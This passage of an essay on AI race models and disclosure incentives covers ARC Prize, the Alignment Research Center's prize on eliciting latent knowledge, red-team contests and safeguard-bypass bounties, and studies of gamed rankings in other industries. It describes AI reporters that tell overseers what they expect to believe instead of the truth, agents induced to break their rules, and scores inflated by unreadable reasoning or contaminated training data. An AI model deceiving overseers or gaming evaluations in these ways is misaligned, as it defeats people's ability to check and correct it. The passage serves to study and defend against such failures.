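Delayed news of a stop weakens this logic, because a company that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. In the paper's numerical example, an endless race would cause a disaster after one period on average. If news of a stop takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive, both companies may still race until a disaster occurs. More dangerous technology makes cooperation easier in this model, because racing becomes less attractive.

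Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company fears its rival might never stop. A company's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being rational and therefore willing to stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the companies may stop at once or race forever. When trust is high, two rational companies almost never race forever.

Faster news does not always help companies that trust each other little. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same numerical example, with trust set to 10%.

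| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| 2 periods | Either stop together at once or race forever |
| 1.25 periods | Race forever |
| Less than 0.83 periods | No longer race forever |

With a delay of 1.25 periods, each company prefers to continue for a while and wait for proof that the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops. When the delay is short enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile because the rival will follow quickly. A partial improvement in transparency can therefore make things worse, even if a larger one would help.

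In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the paper that any slowdown will require companies to share information about their AI development, and will require tools to verify that information. He compares this to nuclear arms control. The paper's model supports his conclusion if the information arrives fast enough, but it also implies that verification cannot make up for a complete lack of trust.

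In a second model, companies can slow down, pause and start again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety research advances at a steady speed and that a disaster can happen only when the leading company is ahead of that research. The companies can avoid all risk by "pacing", or advancing together no faster than safety research.

The paper also examines what happens when companies hide new models for a fixed time before releasing them. If the danger is low, they race no matter how short the delay is, and if it is high, they can keep pacing no matter how long it is. In between, they can keep pacing only if the delay is short, because a long one lets a company build a large lead before its rival can respond. Publishing the gap between internal and public models, as IFP proposes, would help in that middle range.

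### Which assumptions make the difference

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster affects every company equally in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Fudenberg and Koh assume the same, so the disagreement does not come from who suffers in a disaster.

An important difference is that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to what the others do. A team cannot offer to be careful if a rival is too, so it can use information about the rival only to judge how careful it can be and still compete. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies watch each other over time, and one company's restraint can lead the other to hold back too.

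The models also differ in how a race ends. Armstrong and colleagues assume that some team will finish and get most of the benefit, unless enmity is low. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can stop or slow down and still earn money. This is more realistic for companies that already sell AI, but less so if the first company to automate its research could get far ahead of all the others.

Finally, Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are, while the companies in *Racing to Ruin* learn whether a rival has stopped. Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's milestone mostly show competitors how far each company has got. Promptly published monthly figures for the computing power a company uses for research would come closer to showing whether it had slowed down. None of the three papers tests its model on real companies, but together they suggest that governments should ask for such figures before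 they reward milestone announcements.

Total research transparency would reveal both progress and restraint, but it would also shrink the leader's advantage. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the outcome is worst when two rivals are level, because neither can then take any precautions without falling behind. The AI Futures Project can answer that its plan would change the race, because governments would limit the speed of progress and companies would gain less from winning if they had to share their methods.

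### Rewarding or punishing companies in a race

None of the three proposals offers a strong reward to the first company that discloses. Han and colleagues propose ways to study such incentives in an AI race. Companies could reward careful rivals by sharing knowledge with them and punish careless ones by withholding it, much as in the "open net" that Turchin and colleagues described after GoodAI's contest. They could also damage a careless company's reputation, making it harder for that company to recruit. An institution with its own budget could reward and punish companies more forcefully, for example by controlling access to a shared pool of AI research and tools, but it would be expensive to set up.

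The paper is a research agenda, so its evidence comes from general models and experiments on cooperation. These suggest that a reward or penalty should be larger for greater merit or a worse offence, and that its effect on the company should be much larger than the cost of providing it. They also support a policy of "first carrot, then stick", which works better than rewards or punishments alone. Under this policy, an institution rewards cooperation while it is rare and switches to punishing offenders once cooperation is common.

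Suppose there are ten companies and each reward or punishment costs the institution 1. If two companies comply, rewarding them costs 2, while punishing the others costs 8. Once eight comply, rewarding them costs 8, while punishing the others costs 2.

The right incentive also depends on who a disaster would harm. *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) models companies that spend more and develop AI more slowly if they are careful, but risk a disaster if they are careless. This gives each company a private reason to be careful. That reason is weaker when a careless rival can ruin everyone, so outsiders would have to offer larger rewards or threaten larger penalties.

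Few companies publish research metrics so far, so rewards should come before penalties. One option is a shared pool of research open only to companies that publish an agreed set of figures. If the pool included methods for building more capable AI, it could intensify the race in the way Bostrom feared. Limiting it to safety techniques would avoid most of that risk, but would make membership less attractive to a company that cares mainly about staying ahead.

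## Prizes for open methods and for safety ideas

Prizes can pay for open research without the consent of the leading AI companies. ARC Prize, an annual contest run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, pays only entrants who publish code and methods that others can reproduce. Entrants compete on ARC-AGI, a series of tests that prize co-founder François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), found that people with no training could solve every puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

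### The team that kept its code

In 2024 the team MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, two points ahead of the official winner, but gave up the $25,000 first prize by not publishing its code. A start-up that hopes to sell its method has little reason to publish it for that sum. ARC Prize (2024) reported that at least seven well-funded start-ups had changed their plans to work on the test, and admitted that its reward for openness did not suit such teams.

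For 2025, the organisers changed the rules so that teams had to publish their solutions before learning the scores that decided the prizes (ARC Prize, 2025). Those scores came from a second hidden set of puzzles, separate from the hidden set used for the public leaderboard during the contest. Teams could still estimate their chances from the leaderboard, but they could no longer wait until they were certain of winning to decide whether the prize money was worth revealing their methods.

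MindsAI entered again in 2025, published its code and won $5,000 for third place. The new rule may have encouraged the team to publish, but a third-place team also has less reason to keep its methods secret than a first-place team.

The table shows how the contest has grown. The payments for 2024 and 2025 are the sums of the awards that the organisers listed.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
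| Teams | 1,430 | 1,455 | 3,543 on ARC-AGI-2, 4,923 on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Entries | 17,789 | 15,154 | – |
| Papers | 47 | 90 | – |
| Best prizewinning score | 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | 24% on ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Paid to winners | $137,500 | $137,500 | At least $442,500 |

The 2026 figures come from the winner's own press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen won with the Fields Model Initiative, a nonprofit project in Vienna, and received the whole $442,500. Four teams passed 85%, which nobody had reached in the contest before.

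The organisers had also changed what they paid for. In 2025 they offered $700,000 for passing 85% and nobody claimed it. In 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered $150,000 for that, $275,000 for the best written account of a solution and another $275,000 for the eight highest scores. The organisers would remove any contestant in line for a prize who refused to publish. In the separate track for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, teams could win money for publishing their work months before the end. ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first $37,500 of this to three teams for solutions submitted by 30 June. Publishing early puts a team at a disadvantage because it gives rivals time to use the team's method in the same contest.

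Other entrants have reused the published work. The 2025 winner, a team called NVARC, combined an improved version of the 2024 winner's method with parts based on a very small model described in that year's best paper. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) combined NVARC's solution with their own program, which uses no neural network. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC had won with 24% a year earlier, although the two scores may come from different hidden puzzles. This reuse is stronger evidence of useful disclosure than the number of papers, because it shows that outsiders could run what the winners had published.

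### Verified scores for closed models

The largest AI companies want scores on the test but cannot win its prizes with their main products, because the contest computers have no internet access and outsiders can use models such as GPT and Claude only over the internet. ARC Prize tests those models separately. After the companies agree not to retain the hidden puzzles, it sends the puzzles to their servers and publishes the results on a leaderboard with no prize money.

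By December 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC-AGI scores in their model cards, according to ARC Prize (2025). The best commercial model ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 a puzzle, compared with NVARC's 24% at $0.20. A company can therefore gain publicity from a higher score while keeping its method secret, and the prize money could hardly outweigh that benefit.

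In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* explained that GPT-5.6 did much better when it could retain its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the next model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserves what the organisers call "opaque reasoning state". OpenAI had published a useful fact about how to run its models, but the higher score depends on reasoning that the testers cannot read.

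A verified score also doesn't show how a company reached it. When the organisers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although nobody had told it about the puzzles or the colours. They concluded that its training data probably contained a lot of ARC material, and that this may be helping models score higher. They could not tell whether companies had included such material on purpose. Google could answer that by disclosing its training data, but the scoring does not require it to.

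### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

ARC Prize can rank its entries automatically because every puzzle has a known answer. Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* describes five principles for inducement prizes from the computer scientist Stuart Shieber. One is that a prize should reward meeting an absolute standard, not just being the year's best entry. Safety ideas are hard to judge this way. In 2018, GoodAI's judges had to guess how well each proposal would work.

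The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit unconnected to ARC Prize, found a partial substitute in 2022. It asked for solutions to one precisely described problem, and for each solution its researchers tried to think of a case where it would fail.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu had described the problem in a report for the Center in December 2021. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while the diamond's owners watch through a camera. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible action, and the owners pick actions after which the diamond appears safe. But some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the image correctly, the system may need to represent the theft in its internal calculations. Information like this, which the owners need but can't get from the camera, is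 latent knowledge.

The obvious remedy is to train a second component, a "reporter", to answer questions about the vault from the system's internal calculations. The owners can train it only on cases in which they know the right answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- One translates what the system has represented into an answer.
- The other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe.

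The two disagree only when the camera misleads people, which is when the owners need the translator. The challenge was to find a training method that reliably produces the translator. A solution would also help inspectors, who could then put more trust in a model's answers about its own behaviour.

The Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals and received 197. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The contest lasted less than two months and cost about twice as much as a year of ARC Prize awards in either 2024 or 2025.

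In their account of the results, Christiano and Xu wrote that the number and quality of the proposals surprised them, and that some contained tricks or counterexamples they had not seen before. But most proposals explored approaches that the Center had already considered, and many entrants arrived at similar ideas independently. For example, some suggested training several reporters and requiring them to agree, which fails if they all learn to predict what people believe. Others wanted to reject any reporter whose answers were useful for working out what a person would think, but a reporter could pass that check by using a disguised prediction of human beliefs.

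Later researchers made more progress on easier versions of the problem. In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published a way to find apparent knowledge inside a language model without labelled answers, using the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A year later, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that features unrelated to knowledge can satisfy the same rule. Also in 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the question. Using simple measurements of the models' internal activity, they recovered 89% of the lost ability to tell true statements from false ones. But they knew which errors they had planted, so the result falls far short of a method that works in the worst case.

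The Center itself turned to a related idea, detecting when a model reaches an answer for an unusual reason. These studies took up the problem the prize had publicised, but none of them simply tested a winning entry. The prize attracted a lot of outside thought for little money and probably made the problem better known. It did not produce a solution, and no AI company had promised to use one.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

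Another contest in 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize, rewarded evidence instead of solutions. It paid for tasks on which larger language models did worse, since models usually improve as they grow. The organisers, including Ian McKenzie and Ethan Perez, could measure this directly by running each task on models of different sizes, but they still had to judge how much the failure mattered.

The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000, but awarded only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. In one winning task, models read about a bet with bad odds that happened to pay off and had to say whether taking it had been the right decision. Larger models more often judged the decision by its result.

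Many of the failures did not last. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the 11 winning tasks on a larger model and published the results in 2023. Performance kept falling with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved throughout. McKenzie and colleagues accepted in 2023 that trends across model sizes are a less reliable guide to the next model than researchers had thought, which is a useful finding but not the kind the prize was set up to collect.

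The contest also led companies to disclose a little. Anthropic and DeepMind ran the tasks on models that the public could not use and let the organisers publish the results. OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed the model's almost perfect performance on the betting task but gave no results for the other ten tasks in the same comparison. The prize gave OpenAI a flattering result to publish but no reason to reveal more, and the company withheld the model's size and training data from the same report.

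### Contests and bounties for finding flaws

More recent safety contests pay people to find flaws in existing models. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute invited the public to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. Andy Zou and colleagues reported that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and that larger or more capable models were not much safer. In a later contest, whose results were published in 2026, 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The contests used different tasks and models, so the figures do not show a trend.

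Such contests do more for disclosure than prizes for ideas do, because they produce results on named products. But companies can use those results selectively. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it included a chart of Gray Swan's tests in which its model had the best result.

Companies also run contests and bounties themselves, and the terms largely determine what the public learns.

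| Programme | Main payment | Who could take part | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test of new safeguards, February 2025 | $20,000 | Anyone | Overall results |
| OpenAI's bounty on GPT-5's biology safeguards, 2025 | $25,000 | Vetted applicants | Participants must keep findings confidential |
| OpenAI's contest on its open model gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | $500,000 shared among the winners | Anyone | OpenAI promised a report and a set of tests based on the findings |

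Confidentiality makes sense when a finding would help someone obtain dangerous biological information. But it also lets a company pay for evidence of a serious flaw and decide alone whether to disclose it. The contest on gpt-oss-20b was much more open. Anyone could download and examine the model, so OpenAI had less to gain from secrecy.

The kinds of flaws a bounty covers matter as much as the amount it pays. Google's AI bounty, announced in October 2025, pays up to $30,000 for security flaws but nothing for getting a model to produce unsafe content, which users can report through the product instead. A researcher who finds that a model gives dangerous advice may therefore gain more by publishing the finding than by reporting it to Google.

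Anthropic's test is the clearest case in which paid outsiders may have influenced a safety decision. In one week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get past the safeguards. Four passed all eight levels, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. It published the results and, three months later, released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards of the same kind. Anthropic had chosen what to test and was already developing the safeguards, so the contest probably did more to improve them than to change Anthropic's mind.

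### A second prize for the AI race

All these prizes are tiny compared with what the companies hope to earn. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) proposed a government prize for AI that is advanced but falls short of dominating all other AI, so that the AI race would no longer be winner-takes-all.

In their model, two teams decide how much to invest. If a team invests *x* and its rival invests *y*, its chance of building the dominant AI is *ax* / (*b* + *x* + *y*), where *a* is the highest chance its technology allows and *b* measures the difficulty of the research. Each unit of investment costs *c*, and winning is worth 1. Each team wants the best chance of winning it can get without expecting to lose money.

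A team without a rival would then invest *a*/*c* − *b*, the point at which its expected profit reaches zero. The team with the higher figure invests that amount, and the other stays out because it would lose money however much it invested. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that few teams will ever compete seriously.

A second prize worth *α*, which the team can win with probability at most *d*, raises the investment to (*a* + *αd*)/*c* − *b*. A tax at rate *t* on the winner lowers it to (1 − *t*)*a*/*c* − *b*. The table applies these formulas to an example with *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1, *c* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.4.

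| Policy | Investment | Chance of a dominant AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 25% |
| Second prize worth half as much as winning | 1.8 | 32% |
| 25% tax on the winner | 0.5 | 17% |
| 50% tax on the winner | 0 | 0% |

The percentages follow from the model's first equation. The paper's formula for the chance of success with a second prize gives higher figures, which can exceed the maximum, *a*, so the formula seems to be wrong.

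The second prize makes the team invest more and makes a dominant AI more likely. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge this and say it would make public control more urgent. They still favour the prize because they expect greater investment to produce better and friendlier AI, but this is an assumption, since their model has no variable for safety. In a popular article republished by UNU-MERIT, a research institute, Naudé adds that teams would cooperate more and compete less intensely, which the model does not show either.

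A better argument for the idea comes from the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams cut corners because they lose so much if a rival wins. Paying the losing team half the value of success, provided there was no disaster, would have the same effect as halving the enmity between two bitter rivals. In the earlier example with two teams whose capabilities are public, that would cut the average risk of disaster from 30% to 16%.

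The difficulty is that prizes are small compared with the revenue of leading AI companies. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in September. At either rate, a government prize of $1 billion would equal less than six days of revenue, and the entire ARC Prize fund for 2026, $2 million, would equal about 15 minutes of revenue.

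These revenues also weaken the assumption that losers get nothing. Neither company has built an AI that dominates all others, yet both earn tens of billions of dollars a year from their models. The market already pays very large second prizes and companies have kept racing, which fits Naudé and Dimitri's equations better than their hopes for the policy. The argument from the race model could still hold, because a company may believe that the first to automate its research will leave everyone else with nothing.

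Naudé and Dimitri suggest that governments pay the prize by buying the intermediate AI and writing safety requirements into the contract, which may be more useful than the prize itself. A contract worth a small share of revenue could still influence a company that wants government customers, and it could require the company to open its records. Their proposed tax would be highest for the least friendly AI, so it would discourage careless work instead of paying for more work of every kind. To set the rate, though, a government would have to measure how safe each company's AI was, which it could not do from the company's publications.

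## What studies of rankings and prizes found in other industries

Researchers have tested rankings and prizes more rigorously in other industries, where they could compare thousands of restaurants or hundreds of polluting firms instead of a dozen AI companies. But other researchers have challenged some of the best-known results.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing a grade card after each hygiene inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but nobody had posted the results in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) studied whether showing customers the results made restaurants cleaner.

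Hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where restaurants had to display the grade card, and by 3.3 points where display was voluntary. Every restaurant got a card at its next inspection, so Jin and Leslie had no ungraded restaurants for comparison and mainly compared scores before and after the change. They also had to allow for two revisions of the scoring rules, one of which raised scores by about eight points on its own.

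Inspections came at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card provided a better comparison group for revenue. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Once display was compulsory, an A raised revenue by 5.7%, a B raised it by 0.7% and a C lowered it by 1%. For the average restaurant in the study, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

Jin and Leslie also estimated that compulsory display cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, compared with admissions in the rest of California and admissions for other digestive disorders. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identified later debates about similar grades in cities around the world, and found that officials or commentators cited this figure in 61% of them.

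Ho and colleagues had planned to measure the same outcome in a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, but found that admissions varied too erratically. They then extended the Los Angeles hospital data from five years to 26. The longer record showed a large salmonella outbreak, linked to contaminated eggs, that had peaked in Southern California around 1994, just before the original data began. Cases then fell across the region. In 1998, the salmonella rate dropped by 41% in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, and by 20% in Los Angeles.

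The original statistical model also assumed that food-borne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. The table shows why this assumption matters when the comparison group is the rest of Southern California. Its percentages are calculated from Ho and colleagues' figures for changes after grading began.

| Hospital admissions | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | What the original model assumes for the rest |
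|---|---|---|---|
| Food-borne illness | −17% | −17% | −5% |
| Other digestive disorders | +8% | +9% | −5% |

The two regions changed almost identically, so grading had no visible effect. The model instead averaged the two trends outside Los Angeles, which made the city's fall in food-borne illness look exceptional. In a placebo test, Ho and colleagues applied the same model to the other Southern Californian counties, none of which had changed its grading policy, and found an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

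In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that illness in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the evidence of an effect disappears when the data start two years earlier and include the peak of a known outbreak. Handan-Nader and Ho's explanation is more convincing, because the outbreak accounts for the regional pattern and tests for spillovers found nothing significant.

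The illness result therefore deserves little weight. Grades may still have prevented some illness. A few outbreaks cause most hospital cases, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the better study designs could miss even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers responded to the grades stands.

### Polluters, aid agencies and farm inventors

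KLD Research & Analytics rated companies' social and environmental records for investors. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) tested whether poor environmental ratings led firms to improve. Because KLD had expanded its coverage, they could observe firms before and after their first rating. An earlier version, *Shamed and Able* (2007), covered more than 650 American firms. Poorly rated firms improved the most, especially when improving was inexpensive. According to Boston College's summary, firms in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve. A firm first rated after an unusually bad year might have improved anyway, so the result depends on how well the comparison firms match it.

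Sharkey and Bromley (2015) tracked the toxic emissions of firms that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 and of firms it didn't rate. According to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, they found that firms responded to both good and bad ratings. In highly regulated industries, even unrated firms cut emissions as KLD rated more of their peers, perhaps because they expected to be rated next. Simply comparing rated and unrated firms would therefore understate the effect of the ratings.

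Good ratings can also backfire. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) studied KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, and found that firms with favourable ones performed worse afterwards. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, found that KLD's list of a firm's environmental "concerns" summarised its past record fairly well, but its list of "strengths" did not accurately predict pollution or legal violations.

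The Aid Transparency Index is the closest parallel to the rankings of AI companies, because it scores what organisations disclose. Publish What You Fund, a small British nonprofit, uses it to rank agencies that give foreign aid. The 2020 edition scored 47 agencies on 35 indicators (Weaver 2020, *The promise – and pitfalls – of the Aid Transparency Index*). Honig and Weaver (2019), in *A Race to the Top?*, studied whether the index changed the agencies' behaviour, using statistics on the scores and interviews with 465 people in seven countries. They concluded that the index had gained real influence by setting clear benchmarks, and attributed its authority to its independence and its work with agencies and outside reviewers on the scores.

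But agencies' responses varied widely. Comparing an agency's scores with its earlier ones cannot separate the index's effect from the effects of other changes in those years, and people who work on aid transparency may overrate the index's influence. Aid agencies also risk less than AI companies by disclosing information, because rivals cannot use their budgets to take customers from them.

For prizes, the best evidence comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which ran annual competitions for farm technology. In *Inducement prizes and innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) used awards from 1839 to 1939 to test whether prizes led to more and better inventions. Organisers tend to offer prizes in fields that are already advancing, which makes prizes look more effective than they are. But the Society often chose its prize categories by strict rotation, regardless of how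 active each field was. The researchers found that the prizes attracted many more entrants and improved the quality of patents granted around the same time. These effects were especially clear when categories were chosen by rotation.

Medals worked particularly well, and in the 2011 version of the paper Brunt and colleagues rated them above money. That fits the record of ARC Prize, where AI companies seek verified scores that carry no payment. In 2011 they also wrote that inventors moving from other work could not explain the increase, but by 2012 they thought it could explain part of it. Their study is of little help on secrecy, because an inventor with a patent could show a machine to the public and still stop rivals from copying it, whereas an AI company that publishes a training method may lose its advantage.

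### How surgeons and inspectors gamed the grades

New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after heart bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. A surgeon can lower this rate by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. States can adjust the rates for how ill the patients are, but a surgeon may notice risks that the adjustment misses.

For example, a hospital has 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying in surgery and 20 sicker patients with a 10% risk, but the adjustment does not capture this difference. The hospital turns away ten of the sicker patients, who get a weaker treatment and face a 15% risk of dying instead.

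| Hospital's choice | Expected deaths after surgery | Published death rate | Expected deaths among all 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on everyone | 2.8 | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| Turns away ten of the sickest | 1.8 | 2.0% | 3.3 |

The published rate improves even though more patients die. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (*Is More Information Better?*, 2003) looked for this kind of selection in national data from Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. They studied all patients at risk of needing heart surgery, including those who never had it, and compared New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the country. This let them detect effects that the report cards did not show.

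Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons and hospitals graded by report cards selected their patients. Severely ill people had fewer bypass operations and got less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover, according to a University of Bristol summary. The cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but on balance, care used more resources and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers limited this conclusion to the short run. They studied two states and mostly older patients, so the balance could differ elsewhere or after the states improved their adjustments for how ill patients were. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites a later study by Chen and Meinecke that also found patient selection, along with better care, when report cards were public.

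In Los Angeles, inspectors may have distorted the grades. Before the grade cards, hygiene scores formed a smooth curve. Afterwards, a large spike appeared at exactly 90, the lowest score for an A. Jin and Leslie thought the more likely cause was that inspectors overlooked a small violation when a restaurant was a point or two short, though restaurants may have aimed for 90 and stopped there. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. He could do this because the raw inspection records were available, and he recommended that other cities publish theirs.

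Some of these methods could also be used to check AI rankings. In the transparency index, companies that take part choose which model to submit, much as a surgeon chooses patients. The researchers could also score a few models that the companies did not submit, to see whether the companies are as open about those. Looking for a spike in scores just above a grade boundary would not work, because nine or 13 scores are too few to show a pattern.

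### Do AI companies meet the conditions?

The grades in Los Angeles had several advantages that rankings of AI companies mostly lack.

| Condition | Los Angeles restaurants | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| A measure the public understands | One letter, in the window | Letter grades and scores exist, but buyers rarely see them when choosing a model |
| Customers able to switch | More than 20,000 restaurants | Easy for most consumers, costlier for businesses; many people at risk are not customers |
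| Verified data | County inspectors visited every kitchen | Mostly companies' own publications; outside evaluators have seen records at a few |
| A regulator behind the grade | The county could close a restaurant | The EU and California can impose penalties, but not for a low grade |

Where people see a grade can matter a lot. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in which the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with other restaurants. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by another 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. An AI ranking could have a similar effect if it appeared on the marketplaces where businesses choose models.

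Buyers must also want the same thing. Almost everyone prefers a clean kitchen, but Leslie told Stanford GSB (2005) that a single grade for health insurers would work less well, because some people want low prices and others want the best care. He also warned that insurers might change their behaviour to suit the criteria. AI companies' customers also want different things, so a narrow grade, such as one for how a chatbot handles private conversations, would probably influence them more than an overall score.

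Not every condition is necessary. The aid index had neither paying customers nor a regulator behind it, and its influence came from professional norms. Having a regulator was also not enough in Los Angeles. The county had inspected restaurants for years before the cards, but the inspections had not made revenue depend on hygiene. The restaurants met all four conditions, so that case can't show which of them mattered most. The surgeons' report cards failed many patients even though the published deaths were real, because the surgeons could influence which patients the figures covered.

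### A feasible study of an AI ranking

Researchers could compare companies just above and just below the threshold for inclusion in a ranking. For example, if a ranking covered the six highest companies on a public leaderboard, researchers could score those six and the next six before the ranking began and again a year later. They should use only public documents, since asking companies for information can itself prompt disclosure.

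Twelve companies are too few for this design to detect a moderate effect. Among the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 transparency indexes, changes in score ranged from −37 to +31 points, with a standard deviation of about 21. If scores keep varying that much, the ranking would have to raise them by about 37 points for a comparison of six companies with six others to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Some of the variation came from new questions, but even with half as much variation, the effect would have to be about 18 points. For comparison, information that companies newly published during the scoring added only 14 points in 2024. Restricting the study to companies very close to the threshold would make the groups more alike but even smaller. Companies just below the threshold might also start disclosing in case the ranking includes them next, as some unrated polluters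 seem to have done.

A better design would compare different topics within the same companies. Researchers would write 60 questions, pair those of similar difficulty, and pick one from each pair at random. They would announce and score those 30 and keep the other 30 secret. They would record companies' answers to all 60 before and after. If a company newly answered eight of the public questions and three of the secret ones, the estimated effect of scoring would be five questions. A new law or change of management could affect both sets, so it would be less likely to distort the result. Researchers should still leave out questions that a law is about to make companies answer, because the EU's enforcement of its rules could mislead them as the salmonella outbreak did.

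If scoring made no difference, each of the 12 companies would be as likely to improve more on the public set as on the other set, ignoring ties. The chance that at least ten would improve more on the public set would then be only about 2%, so that result would be good evidence of an effect. Nine would be much weaker evidence, since the chance of nine or more is about 7%. Both figures assume that companies act independently, but AI companies often copy one another.

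A company might also neglect the secret topics to concentrate on the public ones, just as hospitals shifted patients to treatments outside the report cards. That would widen the gap between the two sets without making the company more open overall, so researchers would have to check whether disclosure on the secret topics had fallen. They would also have to allow for overlap, because a system card written to answer the public questions may cover some secret ones too and make the effect look smaller than it is.

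Researchers could try an easier version now, using the transparency index's 2025 revision. They could check whether companies were more likely to stop disclosing facts that the index dropped than facts it still scored. The index's researchers did not drop questions at random, so the evidence would be weaker, but the old answers are already public.

Even a clear result from any of these designs would be an average across about a dozen companies. It could not reliably show whether companies that sell to businesses respond more than those that sell to consumers, because each group would have only a handful of companies.
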